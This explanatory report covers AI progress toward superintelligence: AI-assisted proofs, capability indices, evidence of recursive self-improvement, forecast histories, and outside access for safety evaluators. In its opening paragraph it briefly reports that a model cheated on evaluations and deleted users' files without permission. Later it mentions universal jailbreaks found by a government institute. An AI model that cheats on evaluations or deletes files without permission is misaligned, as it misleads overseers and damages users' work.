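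A search for a proof also has to succeed only once. If each of 10,000 agents had one chance in 1,000 of finding the crucial step, there would be a 99.995 per cent chance that at least one found it. By contrast, an assistant that booked hospital appointments correctly one time in 1,000 would be useless. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, cheated more than any other public model it had assessed. According to the Center for AI Safety, several users also reported that the model had deleted files without permission. An OpenAI employee said that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations.

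People still contributed to the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one where two ideas might combine. Alpöge says Claude supplied an essential idea near the end. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. If it is correct, a person could reach the same result, and AI's advantage here would be mostly speed.

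The Riemann proof also does not yet explain much. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians value proofs partly for ideas they can use on other problems. Human experts have already worked through the weaker October proof, so that proof may be more useful to them for now.

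None of this work required a machine to handle an object or wait for a laboratory experiment. Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance, so a superintelligence would not need physical skills. But several projects promise new medicines, which have to work in real bodies.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly matched the new record within days. Epoch reported in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain would take about four months, but Claude Fable 5.2 came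 out about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

That is faster than the earlier trend, but it is only one jump, between models from two companies. The index has no score that represents the best people in every field, so it cannot show how far away superintelligence is. It also leaves out many open-ended tasks because they are hard to score.

### What would count as evidence of self-improvement

If AI is speeding up its own development, laboratories should make faster progress with the same chips and staff. The leading companies keep buying chips and hiring, so their overall progress can't show whether AI is helping. For example, if a laboratory's models gain 14 points in one year and 20 in the next, but its computing power doubled in between, the extra six points may have nothing to do with AI's help. A company could test this by giving half its research teams the newest model and the other half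 last year's. All the teams would get the same number of chips, and the company would count the improvements each half found.

The companies have mostly published figures on how much their researchers use AI. 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI was making 91.3 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind by September, and that Anthropic and OpenAI gave figures between 80 and 90 per cent. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

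Experts disagree about what such figures mean, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automating AI research. Some observers think heavy use of AI shows that fully automated research is on its way. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software researchers already had.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why heavy use can produce only a small gain:

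speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 – p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of total time that AI helps with, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If coding takes a fifth of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.22 times as fast. Instant coding would raise this to just 1.25, because the training runs would take as long as before.

虎嗅网 also argues that progress gets harder once researchers have made the easy discoveries. If each further point of ability takes twice as many experiments as the one before, doubling the experiments adds only one point. This is the disputed step in Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion needs AI's contribution to grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

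### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own laboratory. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate.

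The company counted 11.9 per cent of its code changes as fully autonomous, which according to 虎嗅网 means that a person gave the AI no more than two rounds of instructions. For the other 88.1 per cent, people had to set the direction, correct the work repeatedly or rewrite important parts. AI can therefore write nine-tenths of the code while people still direct most of the changes.

On 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report in an interview. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). By this he meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

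Both accounts can be true if AI is making up for research getting harder. Suppose the laboratory gained 14 points last year and would have gained only 10 this year without AI. If AI adds 4 points, the total is 14 again. AI then accounts for more than a quarter of this year's progress, which Kavukcuoglu could fairly call a major factor, but progress is no faster than last year.

The two accounts also use different standards. The report's standard is whether the entire research process has sped up, while Kavukcuoglu counts any help AI gives in building the next model. An AI that finds bugs in training code meets Kavukcuoglu's description, even if it never makes its successors better at finding them. The interview also came several weeks after the report, so the situation may have changed.

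A large jump in a model's score is not conclusive evidence. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 on its Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model of that class. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind credits the above-trend performance to more computing power and organisational investment. The report is better evidence than the interview because it separates the speed of research from the use of AI, but it still relies on the company's own measurements.

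### Other attempts to measure it

OpenAI has a Recursive Self-Improvement Index, which measures how well a model can contribute to building a better successor. GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety. This suggests that the newer model is a better research tool, but it does not show how much faster OpenAI's research became.

Anthropic tested its models' research judgement by showing them records of real projects up to the point where a researcher had made a mistake, then asking what to do next. Its Mythos model chose a better step than the researcher had in 64 per cent of cases, according to mtslive's *6/4*, a newsletter.

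Anthropic chose cases in which the researcher was wrong, so the result doesn't show whether the model would improve decisions overall. As an invented example, suppose researchers get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. A model that improved 64 of those but made a worse choice in a fifth of the other 900 would spoil 180 good decisions and do harm overall. A fair test has to include decisions the researchers got right. According to the newsletter, models are also still clearly worse than people at choosing which problems to pursue.

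The closest thing to an independent measurement is still an analysis that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham did for METR. They looked at OpenAI's faster progress in predicting text, but couldn't separate AI's help from the effect of more chips.

A proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could produce better evidence about self-improvement. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that on 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a newly trained breakthrough model to develop the next one. He proposed this as a safety measure, but it would also let researchers compare progress before and after staff began using a new model, with roughly the same chips and people. Three months is short for such a comparison, so several companies would probably have to share their results.

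### More copies instead of better ones

AI might also become superintelligent without improving its own design. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) summarises *From AGI to ASI*, a June Google DeepMind report led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg. The report considers a system that never gets beyond human level but becomes cheaper to copy. If the number of copies grew tenfold every year, 1,000 would become 100 million in five years. If those copies shared what they learned and thought 100 times faster than people, they could together count as a superintelligence.

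The report sets the threshold at roughly what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten years, or hundreds of thousands of person-years of work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project was a small version of the same idea. If an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of an expert's, 10,000 agents working for 88 hours do about 440 person-years of work, at 2,000 working hours a year.

This route avoids the disputed step in Good's argument but has other problems. Data centres can't grow tenfold every year, so most of the increase would have to come from running each copy with less computing power. Amdahl's law applies here too, because 100 million copies would still have to wait for an experiment that takes a month. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, so they might be much less useful than 100 million people with different ideas.

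### Past predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of past forecasts. It used 257 predictions about AI, made from the 1950s onwards, which two researchers had collected at the Singularity Institute. The institute was missing its own dates at the time. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a time by which human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala assigned each of these a single date and measured how far ahead it was when the person made the prediction.

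Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Someone who always expects it in 20 years says 1980 in 1960 and 2000 in 1980, so the predicted date keeps moving later. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the old joke that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from misreading a spreadsheet column. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Some people, including I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

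AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes a new analysis by Armstrong, which sorts the predictions by who made them. Among people working on AGI, 54 per cent predicted that it was 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47 per cent of futurists, 27 per cent of other AI researchers and 13 per cent of everyone else. The sample is small, but people who try to build AGI seem more optimistic than other specialists, probably partly because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose that work. The founders of superintelligence projects have made the same choice, so their dates need some discounting even if the founders are sincere.

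A survey from the same period produced more cautious forecasts. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. The median answers were 2040 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom helped to organise, so the sample does not represent the whole field.

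Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon AI that greatly surpasses every person in most professions would follow. The median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years and a 75 per cent chance within 30 years. On these figures, even a correct date for AGI could be decades too early for superintelligence.

### Current dates

Forecasters now expect much shorter timelines. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Legg sees a 65 per cent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). FutureSearch predicts superhuman AI around 2031.

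| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | Even chance by 2040 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |
| FutureSearch, 2026 | Superhuman AI | Around 2031 |

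The forecasts describe different events, so their dates can't simply be averaged. Only FutureSearch's is about AI that exceeds people. Hassabis has the strictest standard for AGI. He has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would be a good test of original thinking if no later physics got into the training data. Legg's forecast is harder to prove wrong because he allows a 35 per cent chance that Minimal AGI will not arrive before 2028.

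Older predictions kept putting AI 20 years away, while Hassabis says he is "updating nearer and nearer". Recent forecasts have sometimes underestimated the speed of progress. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026. But these forecasts were about mathematics, and a system could beat them by decades without being close to doing every job.

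FutureSearch's dates for the six newer laboratories refer instead to frontier models, which it defines as those in the top five on a recognised index. If a company releases nothing, reporting and independent experts have to establish that its model is in the same class. Because the ranking is relative, a start-up could reach the top five with a system well short of superintelligence, or build a remarkable system and rank sixth.

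The ranges in FutureSearch's forecasts matter more than the middle dates. SSI's range covers nearly 12 years, and four of the six laboratories have a range that ends in "never". For Reflection, FutureSearch gives a 10 per cent chance of a frontier model by June 2028 and 25 per cent by September 2029. It also moved all six forecasts later for much the same reason: new companies find it hard to catch up with rich ones. If FutureSearch overestimates that difficulty, all six forecasts are probably too late.

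FutureSearch also has a stake in short timelines, because its reputation depends partly on the forecasts it co-wrote behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI. Its estimates may still be right, but somebody who expects slower progress has reason to give the start-ups a better chance of catching up.

### Who can check the safety claims

The projects differ greatly in how much of their safety work outsiders can check. MIRI published theoretical work for years, and Reflection released its safety findings and the model they describe. SSI has published no safety research. Google DeepMind, though not a superintelligence project, reports that outsiders tested Gemini 4 Argon for risks including cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

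Outside tests can find problems in time to fix them. The UK AI Security Institute took only hours to find "universal jailbreaks" for cyber attacks, meaning general ways of getting round a model's safeguards, in GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it dealt with them before releasing the model to the public. In its latest AI Safety Index, published in July, the Future of Life Institute gave no developer more than a C+, according to the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute judged even the best companies' practices inadequate, though its grades are not neutral because it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

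Testing a finished model does not show how a company uses AI in its own research. In September Anthropic offered to let an outside team examine its training, safety measures and development work with almost the same access as employees, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). OpenAI supported the idea. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received this kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

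| Company | Who gets access | What they can inspect | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six METR staff | Much of what employees can see | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| OpenAI | Four outside organisations | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays |
| Reflection | Anyone | The released model | None |
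| SSI | Nvidia, as an investor | Research that SSI chose to show it | No safety findings published |

Anthropic's arrangement looks the strongest for studying self-improvement, because evaluators can see how staff use a model before its release. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, but its value depends on what each agreement covers. An evaluator who is allowed to examine only a finished model can't tell whether the company used it for months to design its successor.

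This kind of access could help with the gap in the safety arrangements at Meta and OpenAI, whose boards or committees have clear powers over releases but not over models that stay inside the company. Evaluators working there could at least find out how the company uses such a model. Under the arrangements announced so far, they can report a danger but can't order the company to stop.
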